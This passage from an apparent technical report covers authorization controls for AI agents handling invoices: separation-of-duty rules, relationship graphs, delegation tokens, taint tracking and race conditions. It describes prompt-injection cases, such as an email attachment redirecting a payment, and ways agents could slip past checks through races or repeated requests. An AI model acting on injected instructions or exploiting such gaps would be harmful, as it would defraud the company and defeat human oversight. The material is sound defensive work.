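Sentinel caught 267 of the 304 violations. It asked for clarification in 10 of the 37 it missed, but the researchers did not count that as stopping the violation. Sentinel and the filter each wrongly flagged five safe runs. Overall accuracy was 93.0% for Sentinel and 68.8% for the filter. The filter was much cruder than commercial data-leak prevention products, so the comparison shows the value of the hidden facts more than the merits of Sentinel.

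The test conditions were favorable because the researchers wrote the cases, the rules and the graph, and the graph contained every fact the cases required. None of the cases involved people approving their own work, but the finding still applies to R1 because the missing fact is of the same kind. A newer model might be more careful than those in the study, but it would still need a lookup to establish that Dana entered invoice 4711.

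To find out what happens when an organization's records are incomplete, Wu and Gong removed contacts and documents from the graph at random, with 50 trials at each level. In this experiment, Sentinel caught every violation when the graph was complete:

| Share of contacts and documents in the graph | Average share of violations caught |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 86.8% |
| 70% | 68.9% |
| 50% | 51.6% |
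| 0% | 20.0% |

The missing data never caused a false alarm, so no user complaints would have alerted the company to the gaps. Removing the best-connected outside contact reduced detection by 23.3%, while 8 of the 26 contacts and documents that the rules depended on made no difference when removed alone. A company that loads its history into the engine should therefore first check that the data is complete for its busiest vendors and users.

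Wu and Gong suggest that a check should ask for clarification, rather than allow the action, when the graph lacks a relevant person or document. R1's safeguard for invoices is stricter and refuses an approval when `entered_by` is missing or empty. The company can count those refusals to see which imports and older records lack an author.

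## Relationships: whom an agent acts for and who has a conflict of interest

R1 must treat A1 and A2 as one party, so the check needs a stored fact that both agents act for Dana. R4 similarly needs stored facts about relationships between people and vendors.

### Choosing the accountable party

A company could hold four different parties accountable for an agent's actions: the agent itself, the user it is working for, its owner (the employee responsible for its setup) or its operator (the unit that runs it). Suppose Omar, who manages accounts payable, owns A1, A2 and B1, and the IT department operates them:

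| Accountable party | A1 enters, A2 approves | A1 enters, B1 approves | Effect on R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Allowed | Allowed | Dana can approve her own invoices through a second agent |
| User | Refused | Allowed | Works, except for agents that have no user |
| Owner | Refused | Refused | Lee can't check Dana's work through an agent |
| Operator | Refused | Refused | No agent can approve an invoice that another agent entered |

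The user is usually the best choice, because Dana instructs both A1 and A2 and would gain from a false invoice. Brewer and Nash made a similar choice for ordinary programs in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). They defined a user as a human being and rejected treating each combination of user and process as a separate subject, because a user could then get around a restriction by opening a second process.

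Under this choice, Omar could enter an invoice himself and change B1's instructions so that it approves whatever he enters. R1 would still count Omar and Lee as two parties. Counting Omar as a party to everything his agents do would prevent this but also block all the legitimate approvals in the table. It is more practical to require a second person to review changes to an agent's instructions.

Some agents have no user. For example, agent N1 might read suppliers' emails overnight and enter the invoices it finds. It makes sense to hold the owner of such an agent accountable. Auth0, which sells identity software, recommends listing who is accountable for an agent's behavior in its directory entry. If Omar owns N1, his other agents can't approve N1's invoices when they are working for him, but Dana's can. The gateway should refuse finance calls from an agent with neither a user nor an owner.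 A second overnight agent with a different owner could still approve N1's invoices under R1, although no person would have looked at them. A company that objects to this can refuse approvals from any agent without a user.

Two agents aren't one party just because they run on the same language model. As Zhou and Zhang note, tasks that share a model can have different identities and permissions. If sharing a model made agents one party, a company that used only one model could never have one agent approve another's invoice. But separation of duty is also supposed to catch honest mistakes, and two agents with the same model are more likely to misread an invoice in the same way. Hidden instructions that fool A1 may also fool B1. R1 can't detect these shared failures, so Lee should check the invoices for large payments himself.

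### Tuples and graph checks

Relationship-based access control grants or denies access by following stored links between people and things. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres et al., 2019) describes the system Google built on this idea for services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. The system held more than two trillion links. Two open-source engines, OpenFGA and AuthZed's SpiceDB, follow its design. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that AuthZed was extending its support for AI agents.

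Zanzibar stores each relationship as a tuple of the form `object#relation@user`. The tuple `agent:A1#acts_for@user:dana` means that A1 acts for Dana. The last part can also be a set of users. For example, `invoice:4711#approver@team:payables#member` makes every member of the payables team an approver of invoice 4711.

To check whether user U has a relation to an object, the engine evaluates this expression:

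CHECK(U, object#relation) = ∃ tuple object#relation@U ∨ ∃ tuple object#relation@U′, where U′ = object′#relation′ and CHECK(U, U′)

U has the relation if a tuple names U directly or names a set that contains U. Finding out whether the set contains U takes another check, which may lead to a further set. Pang and colleagues call this "pointer chasing".

An administrator can also define computed relations, which the engine works out from other relations when it needs them. OpenFGA's *Configuration Language* and AuthZed's *Schema Language* give the equivalent operators:

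| Operation | Zanzibar | OpenFGA | SpiceDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in either set | union | `a or b` | `a + b` |
| Users in both sets | intersection | `a and b` | `a & b` |
| Users in one set but outside another | exclusion | `a but not b` | `a - b` |
| Follow a link to another object | `tuple_to_userset` | `a from b` | `b->a` |

Duty rules need the exclusion operator more than any other. In SpiceDB, union takes precedence over exclusion, so `approver - entered + manager` means `approver - (entered + manager)`, which would stop every manager from approving anything. AuthZed recommends adding parentheses.

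### R1 and R4 as a relationship model

The following OpenFGA model has relations for "acts for", "entered" and "has an interest in":

```
model
  schema 1.1

type user

type agent
  relations
    define acts_for: [user]

type team
  relations
    define member: [user]

type vendor
  relations
    define parent: [vendor]
    define interested: [user] or interested from parent

type invoice
  relations
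    define vendor: [vendor]
    define approver: [team#member]
    define calling_agent: [agent]
    define entering_agent: [agent]
    define entered: [user] or acts_for from entering_agent
    define conflicted: entered or interested from vendor
    define can_approve: (approver and acts_for from calling_agent) but not conflicted
```

Square brackets list what a tuple may contain, so `acts_for: [user]` means an agent can act for users. Someone has an interest in a vendor if a tuple names them or they have an interest in its parent company. Someone counts as having entered an invoice if they typed it in or the agent that entered it acts for them. The last line applies R1 and R4 by excluding anyone with a conflict.

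The company has stored these tuples:

```
agent:A1#acts_for@user:dana
agent:A2#acts_for@user:dana
agent:B1#acts_for@user:lee
team:payables#member@user:dana
team:payables#member@user:lee
invoice:4711#approver@team:payables#member
invoice:4711#entering_agent@agent:A1
invoice:4711#vendor@vendor:V9
vendor:V9#parent@vendor:H3
```

H3 is a holding company that owns V9. When agent A2 calls `approve_invoice`, the gateway checks whether Dana has the relation `can_approve` to invoice 4711. It includes a temporary tuple, `invoice:4711#calling_agent@agent:A2`, in the request. OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* uses temporary tuples in the same way to confirm that the calling agent is the one assigned to the task.

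The table follows the check for Dana, for Lee, and for Lee again after he declares shares in H3, which adds the tuple `vendor:H3#interested@user:lee`:

| Step | Dana, through A2 | Lee, through B1 | Lee, after declaring his shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person an approver? | Yes, through the payables team | Yes | Yes |
| Does the calling agent act for this person? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did this person enter the invoice? | Yes: 4711 leads to A1, which leads to Dana | No | No |
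| Does this person have an interest in the vendor? | No | No | Yes: 4711 leads to V9, then H3, then Lee |
| Result | Refused by R1 | Allowed | Refused by R4 |

The last column shows the main advantage of a graph. The engine found Lee's interest in V9 through H3, so nobody had to record it. If V9 gets a new owner, changing one tuple updates R4 for all of V9's invoices.

The gateway can check R2 the same way, using a relation from each vendor to the person who created it. None of these operators counts people, so the gateway still has to check R3 elsewhere, for example in Rego.

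The model uses current `acts_for` tuples to decide who is accountable for past actions, so reassigning an agent can produce the wrong result. Suppose A1 enters invoice 4711 for Dana on Monday, and on Tuesday an administrator reassigns A1 to Lee by replacing its `acts_for` tuple. The engine now follows the link from 4711 to A1 to Lee, so it refuses Lee's approval and allows Dana's. If an agent acts for both of them, the engine wrongly treats both as having entered every invoice the agent entered. The gateway should therefore identify the accountable party when the action happens and store `invoice:4711#entered@user:dana`. The `acts_for` tuples are then needed only to check whom an agent may act for at the time of a call.

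OpenFGA's own guidance treats agents differently because it aims to limit their permissions. *AI Agent Authorization* argues that "on behalf of" is not the same as "as", and that each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. In an example from *Modeling Agents as Principals*, the reporter of a software issue can be either a user or an agent. Separate identities let the company revoke A2's access without changing Dana's. But if the company used the same pattern for `entered` and checked A2 by name, it would find that A2 had never entered anything. For duty rules, the company needs the agent's link to the person as well as the agent's own identity.

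### The Chinese wall

R4 depends on interests that exist before the agent does anything, but a person can also acquire a conflict by reading confidential data. Brewer and Nash described a policy for financial firms, known as the Chinese wall, under which an analyst who has seen one client's confidential data may not see a competitor's. Their model groups files into company datasets and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. In their example, Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B are in one class and Bank-A is in another. A new analyst may open any of the three datasets. After she opens Oil Company-A's, she can still open Bank-A's, but the system blocks Oil Company-B's.

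Let N(u, c) be true if user u has had access to file c. Each file c belongs to a company y(c) and a conflict class x(c). The system grants u access to a file r only if

for every c with N(u, c) true: x(c) ≠ x(r) or y(c) = y(r)

Every file the user has already opened must belong either to the same company as the requested file or to a different class. When the system grants the request, it must also set N(u, r) to true. Otherwise N would stay empty, and every request would pass.

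Suppose the example company also pays invoices for outside clients, among them two competing oil companies. An OpenFGA model of the wall needs only a few relations:

```
type client
  relations
    define staff: [user]
    define competitor: [client]
    define accessed: [user]
    define can_read: staff but not accessed from competitor
```

The company stores tuples that record each oil company as the other's competitor. When A1 asks on Dana's behalf to read Oil A's contract, the check succeeds. The gateway must then write `client:oil_a#accessed@user:dana` before it releases the contract, and refuse the call if the write fails. When A2 later asks for Oil B's contract, the engine follows the link from Oil B to Oil A, finds the tuple recording Dana's access, and refuses. An OpenFGA check only reads tuples, so the gateway's developers have to add the write themselves.

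R1 needs records only of calls that change an invoice, but the wall needs a record of every read. A company that uses the wall can't let read-only calls through when the policy engine is down, although it could with R1 to R4. It also can't freely delete `accessed` or `entered` tuples, because the rules depend on that history. OpenFGA advises developers to delete all of a task's tuples when the task ends, which makes sense for temporary permissions but would erase the history here.

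Brewer and Nash compared their policy with the Bell-LaPadula model, a military model based on security labels fixed in advance. They found that labels could either enforce the restriction or preserve the analyst's free choice of client, but not both. If an analyst fell ill and a manager wanted to give her client to a colleague, the manager could not tell from the labels whether the colleague had already read a competitor's files.

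Brewer and Nash also proved that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class. A firm with five competing car makers as clients therefore needs at least five analysts. Running more agents doesn't lower that number, because each agent acts for an employee and the limit applies to employees.

The access rule alone allows an indirect leak. If Dana's agent copies Oil A's figures into the bank's file, Lee can read them there even if he works on Oil B. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that nobody may write to one client's files while able to read another client's confidential data. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) pointed out that this rule permits very few writes. An agent that has read two clients' contracts could not enter an invoice for either.

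### Carrying both identities in a token

All these checks depend on the gateway knowing which person a call is for. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to obtain a token for one party acting on behalf of another. The agent's software sends a login server two tokens, one that identifies Dana and one that identifies A2. The server checks them and can issue a new token that contains both identities:

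```
{"sub": "dana",
 "act": {"sub": "A2",
         "iss": "https://agents.example.com"}}
```

The token's outer `sub` is the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` is the agent. The `iss` field inside `act` identifies the system that assigned the agent's name, so that an agent named A2 at another company can't pass for this one. The April 2026 draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes making this field mandatory, but authorization servers may not support the draft.

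McGuinness also warns against inferring the agent from `client_id`, the identifier of the registered application, because several agents may share one registration. The draft leaves each company to decide whether a given agent may act for a given user. In the OpenFGA model, the `acts_for` tuples record these decisions. The gateway takes Dana's name from `sub` for the check and A2's name from `act` for the temporary tuple.

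Jones and colleagues call this arrangement delegation. They distinguish it from impersonation, in which the token makes the agent indistinguishable from the user. R1 still works with an impersonation token, because the token identifies Dana. But the gateway can't confirm that A2 may act for her, and an investigator can't tell A2's approvals from Dana's own. N1, the overnight agent, fits neither arrangement because it acts for nobody when it runs. Its token would name only N1, so the gateway has to look up N1's owner.

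A shared service account loses much more information about whom each agent acts for. If every agent logs in as `svc-finance`, the history shows only that `svc-finance` entered invoice 4711, and R1 blocks approvals by all agents, including Lee's. An administrator who exempts the account to get payments moving also lets Dana approve her own invoices. In its post *OPA for Protecting AI Agents and Agentic Stacks*, the authorization vendor Permit.io accepts service accounts only for narrow infrastructure work that doesn't depend on a user.

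The same Permit.io post shows how to handle agents that start other agents. The request to the policy engine includes a delegation chain, and a Rego policy checks that the chain begins with the user, ends with the calling agent, has no gaps and contains no expired step. This check helps only if the chain comes from a trusted source. In McGuinness's draft, the server that issues a token doesn't independently authenticate the earlier agents named in it. R1 needs only the person named in `sub`, so it still works if each token exchange keeps that name. If an exchange replaces "dana" with "A1", the gateway should refuse the call or look up the person in a trusted record.

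### Wrong and missing tuples

A relationship engine treats a missing tuple as a missing relationship. If the missing tuple should have excluded somebody, the engine allows the call and nobody notices, as with the missing records in Wu and Gong's experiment.

R1's safeguard against a missing author needs an extra tuple here. When an invoice gets an author, the finance system also writes a tuple such as `invoice:4711#has_author@user:*`, where the asterisk stands for all users, and `can_approve` requires that tuple.

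An undeclared interest is harder to deal with. If Lee never reports his shares in H3, his approval of invoice 4711 looks the same as an honest one. The company can require a tuple showing that he has filed a declaration, with a condition that makes it expire after a year. This blocks people who forgot to file, but it can't reveal false declarations. To find those, the company has to compare its tuples with outside evidence, such as company registers. It can also compare vendors' bank accounts with the payroll, since a match suggests that an employee is being paid as a supplier.

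The Chinese wall has a similar gap because Brewer and Nash's system starts with an empty record and covers only information held on the computer. If the company turns the system on today, it will treat Dana as a new analyst even if she used to work for Oil A or read its contracts last year. The company should first load old access logs and ask staff about previous jobs.

Duplicate records can also hide a conflict. If the vendor list includes V9 again as V31, Lee's interest in H3 blocks only the invoices under V9 unless someone also links V31 to H3. Even correct tuples can cause errors if they reach the engine late.

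Anyone who can write tuples can defeat the rules, so agents and their users must not be able to change `acts_for`, `entered` or `interested`. Auditors can look for errors by listing everyone who has a relation to an object. Zanzibar's Expand request does this, following computed relations as well as stored tuples. If the list of people who entered an invoice is empty, or includes someone who left the company before the invoice arrived, a tuple is missing or wrong.

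## Where a call's arguments came from: provenance and taint labels

Suppose `release_payment` takes a bank account number as well as an invoice number, and B1 calls it for invoice 4711 with account 5520-1187. The payment is proper if B1 copied the account number from V9's vendor record, but the money may go to a thief if B1 copied it from an email attachment saying that V9 has changed banks. The two calls are identical, and both pass R1 to R4 if the right people entered and approved the invoice. To tell them apart, the check needs the account number's provenance, a record of where it came from.

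Approvals raise the same problem, because an "approved" flag may come from Lee or from an agent's note saying that Lee approved. Zhou and Zhang distinguish sources that may supply evidence from those that may authorize an action. In their example, a workflow lets a source answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft may leave the company. This limits what the source can express but doesn't give it the right to approve. They also warn that a summary can mix facts with approvals, so that a later reader can't tell who approved what.

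Removing an argument is sometimes the easiest fix. If the server behind `release_payment` looks up V9's account itself, no agent can supply a wrong one. But `create_vendor` has to take the account number from a document the supplier sent, and an approver has to rely on some evidence.

### FORGE's graph of events

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that tracks which earlier events may have influenced each tool call. FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results in a graph, where an edge from one event to a later one means the later event may depend on the earlier one. It orders each agent's own events, puts a message before whatever its reader does next, and puts a tool call before its result. Two agents working at the same time don't affect each other's history unless a message or result links them.

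The edges record possible influence. FORGE treats the model as a black box, so it links each message the model writes to every message the model received. For a rule that blocks tainted calls, an unnecessary edge can only cause extra blocking, but a missing edge can let an attack through. The risk is reversed for a rule that requires an approval somewhere in the history, because an unnecessary edge could make an unrelated approval count.

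A taint label marks data that came from, or was influenced by, an untrusted or restricted source. FORGE spreads labels with rules in Datalog, which allows the recursion that Rego lacks. A policy for payments could look like this:

```
Tainted(e) :- OutsideText(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- ReleasePayment(a), Tainted(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first rule taints any event that brings in text from outside, such as the result of opening the attachment. The second taints every event that depends on a tainted one. Because this rule refers to itself, the label can travel any number of steps, here from the attachment to B1's next message and then to the payment call, which the third rule denies.

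FORGE decides on a call in five steps:

1. It intercepts the call and finds the message that led to it.
2. It waits until the policy engine has received every event in that message's history.
3. It gathers facts about the call, the caller's verified identity and the graph.
4. The engine derives everything that follows from those facts and the policy, which usually takes less than a millisecond.
5. If the result includes `Deny`, FORGE blocks the call and tells the agent why. If it includes only `Allow`, the call goes ahead. If it includes neither, a default applies.

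Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no call forbidden by the policy will run, provided that mediation is complete and observation is faithful. Observation is faithful when the facts given to the engine correctly describe the events, dependencies and identities that the policy uses. Both conditions can fail. FORGE wraps functions in the agent's program, so it misses a raw network connection that bypasses them. The engine may also decide before the graph is complete if one function starts several tasks at once. As with hooks, Dana must not be able to change the agent's program.

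### Results with FORGE

Palumbo and colleagues tested two FORGE policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Each setup went through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times. In the results below, the agent also saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which is a simple defense in itself:

| Added defense | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
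|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of allowed tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

FIDES is an earlier system that labels data as untrusted or confidential. Its policy blocks consequential calls once the agent's context contains untrusted text. The provenance policy examines individual arguments, so it lets more useful calls through, but the agent still completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks than without FORGE. Many of the attacks counted as successful under FORGE were attempts that it had blocked. Excluding those, the attack success rate was 0.3% under the FIDES policy and 0.2% under the provenance policy. In all the remaining cases, the agent recommended an attacker's hotel in its final answer, which requires no tool call.

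The second test used MALADE, a group of agents that assess whether a class of drugs affects a particular health outcome. Before an agent could request drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration, it needed a supervisor's approval and a user with the right role. The researchers ran three questions five times each. The agents made 40 unauthorized requests without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both setups. Average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with FORGE.

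This test shows that FORGE can enforce an order of steps, but it is weak evidence that FORGE can enforce separation of duty. When FORGE blocked a request, it returned an instruction to call the approval tool repeatedly until the agent got approval. A company whose approvers gave in to repeated requests would have no real second check.

The third test used τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times. FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The airline gains came from tasks in which FORGE blocked at least one call. Success on those tasks rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, probably because the agent learned why its call had failed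 and corrected it.

The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to a reservation, but it accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation, even one about a different reservation. A payment rule written this way would let Lee's approval of one invoice release the money for another.

### Matching values or spreading labels

A simpler method compares an argument with the output of an earlier tool call. For example, a Dogwood rule from AWS requires the receiving account to equal one that a lookup returned. This test is easy to audit and always gives the same answer for the same history, but it rejects correct values whose format has changed. If the vendor record contains "5520-1187" and B1 writes "55201187", the match fails.

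*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts correct arguments by how the agent arrived at them. The agent may copy a value from text still in view or from a part of the history that someone has since cut. It may also reformat a value, use a default from the tool's description, or infer something new. Exact matching against a full history handles the copies. For reformatted account numbers, the gateway can remove spaces and hyphens before comparing. For some inferred values, it can repeat the inference. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, FORGE's provenance policy independently finds the largest file in the listing and checks that the agent chose the same one.

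Matching can also accept a wrong value. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) warns that a value may appear in the context by coincidence. If the gateway searched all earlier outputs for 5520-1187, the fraudulent attachment would match. The rule must therefore name the source, in this case the lookup of V9's record. Some arguments have no source to match. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) exempts text that an agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, but still requires a source for the recipient.

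Spreading labels avoids the formatting problem because the label follows the data whatever form it takes, but it also blocks legitimate calls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a system currently has to assume a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs, so eventually every piece of data has every label. Agents in accounts payable read suppliers' emails all day. Under the three Datalog rules above, B1 could not release any payment after opening its first attachment, even to an account taken from the vendor record.

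*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) measured this effect in 140 cases where untrusted text did not influence the later action. FIDES wrongly flagged 94 of them, while the paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint, flagged one. Despite these false alarms, FIDES also missed 23 of 40 cases in which untrusted text did influence which steps the agent took.

Developers can reduce the excess in several ways. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a call and drops the labels of the others. With one small model as the agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes, and none of 34 attack calls got through. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that giving sensitive tools to separate agents also helps but can't eliminate the problem.

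FORGE's provenance policy combines both methods. It lets a tainted call proceed if the destination appears in the user's request or in records that the operator maintains. On AgentDojo, this nearly doubled the number of completed tasks compared with the FIDES policy, at a similar rate of successful attacks. For payments, the third Datalog rule would become:

```
Deny(a) :- ReleasePayment(a), Tainted(a),
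           not AccountFromVendorRecord(a).
```

B1 can now read attachments and still pay V9 at the account on record. But the company should not treat the user's request as trusted, as FORGE does, or Dana could type in an account number of her own.

### Letting a model classify the source

Some systems use a language model to identify an argument's source when matching and simple rules fail. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, which tries an exact match first, then heuristics, then a model. PACT sets a separate trust requirement for each argument, so a web page may supply the body of an email but not its recipient. A value made from several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted one.

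PACT made no errors in the researchers' diagnostic tests when it had perfect information about sources. On 20 real MCP tools, it correctly identified the source only 77.4% of the time. On AgentDojo, it stopped every attack against the three strongest models, but the agents completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of the tasks.

ActGov, the checking layer from Zhang and colleagues, has an isolated model assign each argument to one of six classes by source: named by the user as a target, taken from a trusted document, implied by the task's context, taken from injected text, made up by the agent, or unknown. ActGov then applies fixed rules to these classes. One rule blocks a call if its target came from injected text. Another, used for only one of the two benchmarks, requires approval if the agent made up a value.

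The rules always give the same decision for the same classes, but the model that assigns those classes might classify the same account number differently on a second run, or after an attacker rewords the attachment. Zhang and colleagues check the rules with a solver before deployment. This shows that the rules behave correctly for every combination of classes, but not that the model chose the right class for 5520-1187.

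Ma and colleagues' experiments suggest one way such a model could go wrong. They gave four models a shortened history that showed a wrong value but not the source of the correct one. All four tended to rate the wrong value higher. Three of them also received the full history, and with it they separated right values from wrong ones almost perfectly. The models were judging whether values were correct rather than where they came from, but a classifier that sees a shortened history could easily make a similar mistake.

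Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four agent models. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and at most 0.7% succeeded on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must follow some legitimate instructions from third parties. ActGov reduced the share of ordinary tasks that DeepSeek-v4-pro completed from 87.8% to 75.5% on AgentDojo and from 76.7% to 60.0% on AgentDyn. When the researchers swapped the two benchmarks' policy sets, completion fell to 22.4% and 10.0%. A company would therefore have to develop its policies on its own finance tasks.

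### When the second check relies on the first agent

R1 lets B1 approve invoice 4711 because Dana entered it and B1 acts for Lee. But Lee's approval adds little if B1 relies only on information from Dana's agent. Suppose the company adds a `record_receipt` tool, which records that goods have arrived, and requires an independent receipt before anyone approves an invoice.

A1 enters invoice 4711 and writes a note that the goods arrived in full. Agent C1, which works for Omar, reads the note and calls `record_receipt`. The warehouse system lists Omar as the receipt's author. When B1 looks up the receipt, three different people seem to have done the three steps, but the only evidence of a delivery is A1's note.

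A label for each person exposes this. In the rules below, `DependsOn` links events across all the agents, and `_` stands for any value:

```
From(e, p) :- DoneFor(e, p).
From(e, p) :- DependsOn(e, d), From(d, p).

Tied(r, i)   :- RecordReceipt(r, i), EnteredBy(i, p), From(r, p).
Supported(i) :- RecordReceipt(r, i), From(r, _),
                EnteredBy(i, _), not Tied(r, i).
Deny(a)      :- ApproveInvoice(a, i), not Supported(i).
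```

The first two rules label each event with the person it was done for and with everyone whose agents may have influenced it. `Tied` finds receipts influenced by whoever entered the invoice. `Supported` requires a receipt that isn't tied, and it fails if the gateway doesn't know who was behind the receipt or who entered the invoice. The last rule denies an approval without such a receipt. The outcome depends on what C1 read:

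| What C1 read before recording the receipt | Labels on the receipt | B1's approval |
|---|---|---|
| A1's note | Omar, Dana | Refused |
| The warehouse's scanner log | Omar | Allowed |
| Both | Omar, Dana | Refused |

The rules over-block in the third row, because the scanner log alone would have justified the receipt. The company can avoid this by starting C1 in a fresh context for each delivery, without A1's note. The rules test the call that created the receipt instead of B1's lookup of it, because the lookup's result would also carry Dana's label if B1 had read A1's note first.

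Having another model rewrite A1's note would not remove the label. In *SPA* (2026), which applies labels to an agent's plan, an isolated model's output inherits the labels of its inputs. The same applies to decisions. If C1 records a receipt only because of an instruction in the note, the receipt inherits the label even if it contains none of the note's words.

The gateway has to store the labels with the receipt, since B1 may not act until days later. It also has to capture the exchange between the agents. If Dana phones Omar to say the goods have arrived, the graph contains no edge between them, and the receipt C1 records on his instructions looks independent.

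## Concurrent calls: keeping the check and the record in step

The checks described so far assume that the record is up to date when the engine reads it. If two calls arrive at nearly the same time, the engine may check one before the gateway has recorded the other. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which step finishes first.

### The race on R1

Suppose the gateway uses the basic object rule, which refuses an approval only if the history shows that the caller entered the invoice. A1 enters an invoice for Dana, while A2 watches the list of open invoices and approves 4711 as soon as it appears:

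| Step | A1's call | A2's call | History of 4711 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gateway allows `enter_invoice` | | Empty |
| 2 | The finance system creates invoice 4711 | | Empty |
| 3 | | The gateway reads the history and allows `approve_invoice` | Empty |
| 4 | The gateway records the entry | | Dana entered it |
| 5 | | The finance system approves the invoice, and the gateway records it | Dana entered and approved it |

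Both checks read an empty history, so both calls pass.

R1's safeguard against a missing author stops this version of the race, because at step 3 the history doesn't show who entered the invoice. But the safeguard doesn't help once the history lists an author. Suppose Lee entered 4711 last week, and the company has added an `edit_invoice` tool. A1 uses it to raise the amount, which makes Dana an author too. If A2 asks to approve the invoice before the gateway records the edit, the history still lists only Lee, and the approval passes. R3 would catch this at payment, when the history is complete, but only for invoices above 10,000 dollars.

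Such a race would rarely happen by accident, because the gap between the edit and its record is probably well under a second. But Dana can tell her agents to keep trying until they succeed. Bui, Stoller and Sharma's *Fast Distributed Evaluation of Stateful Attribute-Based Access Control Policies* describes a "devious user" who deliberately exploits such a race to get past a Chinese wall. The user asks one server for company A's documents and another for its competitor's at the same time. Neither server has a record of the other request, so both grant access.

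The problem is older than AI agents. Dhankhar, Kaushik and Wijesekera found in *XACML Policies for Exclusive Resource Usage* that XACML, a standard access-control language, could express but not enforce a rule against holding two conflicting roles at once, because enforcement did not account for concurrent requests.

### Adding up requests or responses

A spending limit has the same weakness. InfoQ reports an example from AWS in which an agent sends three transfers of 2,000 dollars at once under a limit of 5,000 dollars. The outcome depends on whether the Dogwood rule adds up `response` events or `request` events, which include the current call:

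| Transfer | Total of responses | Decision | Total of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | Allowed | 2,000 | Allowed |
| Second | 0 | Allowed | 4,000 | Allowed |
| Third | 0 | Allowed | 6,000 | Denied |

Under the first rule, $6,000 leaves the account because no transfer has finished when the engine checks the next one. The second rule stops the third transfer.

However, when the engine counts requests, failed transfers also count toward the limit. If the bank rejects the second transfer, only 2,000 dollars have left the account, but the total of requests is still 4,000, so the engine denies a retry. On AgentCore, the failed request can count against the limit for up to 24 hours.

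Subtracting `error` events would not fix this, because AWS also records calls denied by policy as errors. An agent could then lower its own total by attempting transfers that it knew the engine would deny. A company that keeps its own log can record bank rejections separately and subtract only those. A transfer that timed out should still count until someone confirms that the money did not leave.

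In general, a rule that forbids something should count requests, and a rule that requires an earlier step should count responses. If R3 counted requests, an approval that the finance system had rejected could help release a payment. AWS's example rule for single-use approvals wrongly counts responses. It treats an approval as used only after the trade's response arrives, so two large trades sent together could share one approval.

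R1 needs both kinds of event. It can count requests to edit an invoice, but the number of a new invoice comes in the response, so R1 has to wait for that and rely on the safeguard until then.

### Five repairs

A company can prevent these races in several ways:

| Repair | What it guarantees | After a crash or retry | Cost in parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authorization at a time per session | Each check sees earlier requests in the same session | A retry counts as another request | Every call in the session waits its turn for a check |
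| Lock on the invoice | Calls that use the lock never overlap on the same invoice | The lock may remain until it expires | Calls on the same invoice wait |
| Reservation before execution | Later checks see calls that are still running | The reservation remains until someone resolves it | No waiting, but some unnecessary refusals |
| Conditional update | The change happens only if the invoice is the same as when the gateway checked it | The update happened completely or not at all | No long waits, but the losing call must start again |
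| Serializable transaction | Calls have the same effect as if they had run one after another | The database undoes unfinished work | Conflicting calls wait or restart |

### Locking the session or the invoice

AgentCore processes only one authorization at a time, which makes the total of requests reliable within a session. But the tool runs after the authorization has ended, so the next check may still happen before the first call's response arrives. AWS advises developers to wait for a response before sending a call that depends on it. An honest agent can do this, but if Dana is trying to get around R1, her agents have no reason to wait.

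A lock per session also fails when two sessions affect the same invoice. Suppose Dana opens two chats. A1's edit of invoice 4711 holds the first session's lock and A2's approval of it holds the second's, so neither call waits for the other. Even if the gateway looks up the authors on the invoice itself, A2's check can read them before A1's edit changes them. Giving Dana one shared session would queue her calls, but Lee's calls still wouldn't wait for hers.

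The lock should therefore cover whatever the rule reads, which for R1 is the invoice. The gateway locks invoice 4711 before reading its history and releases the lock only after the finance system has responded and the gateway has recorded the result. Calls about other invoices continue in parallel. A spending limit for Dana needs a lock on her total, because her payments may concern many invoices.

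Dhankhar and colleagues added locks of this kind to XACML. Their rule concerns a user's active roles, so the engine locks all of that user's sessions before it evaluates the rule. It then updates the record of roles and releases the locks.

If the gateway crashes while it holds a lock, nobody can use the invoice until the lock expires or someone clears it. But a gateway that was only slow may resume after its lock has expired and finish a change while another call is running. In the design by Dhankhar and colleagues, the program that manages a resource verifies the lock before each update. If the finance system did the same, it would stop the late change. Employees who edit invoices on the finance system's own screen must use the same locks, or they can still cause the race.

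### Reservations and usage control

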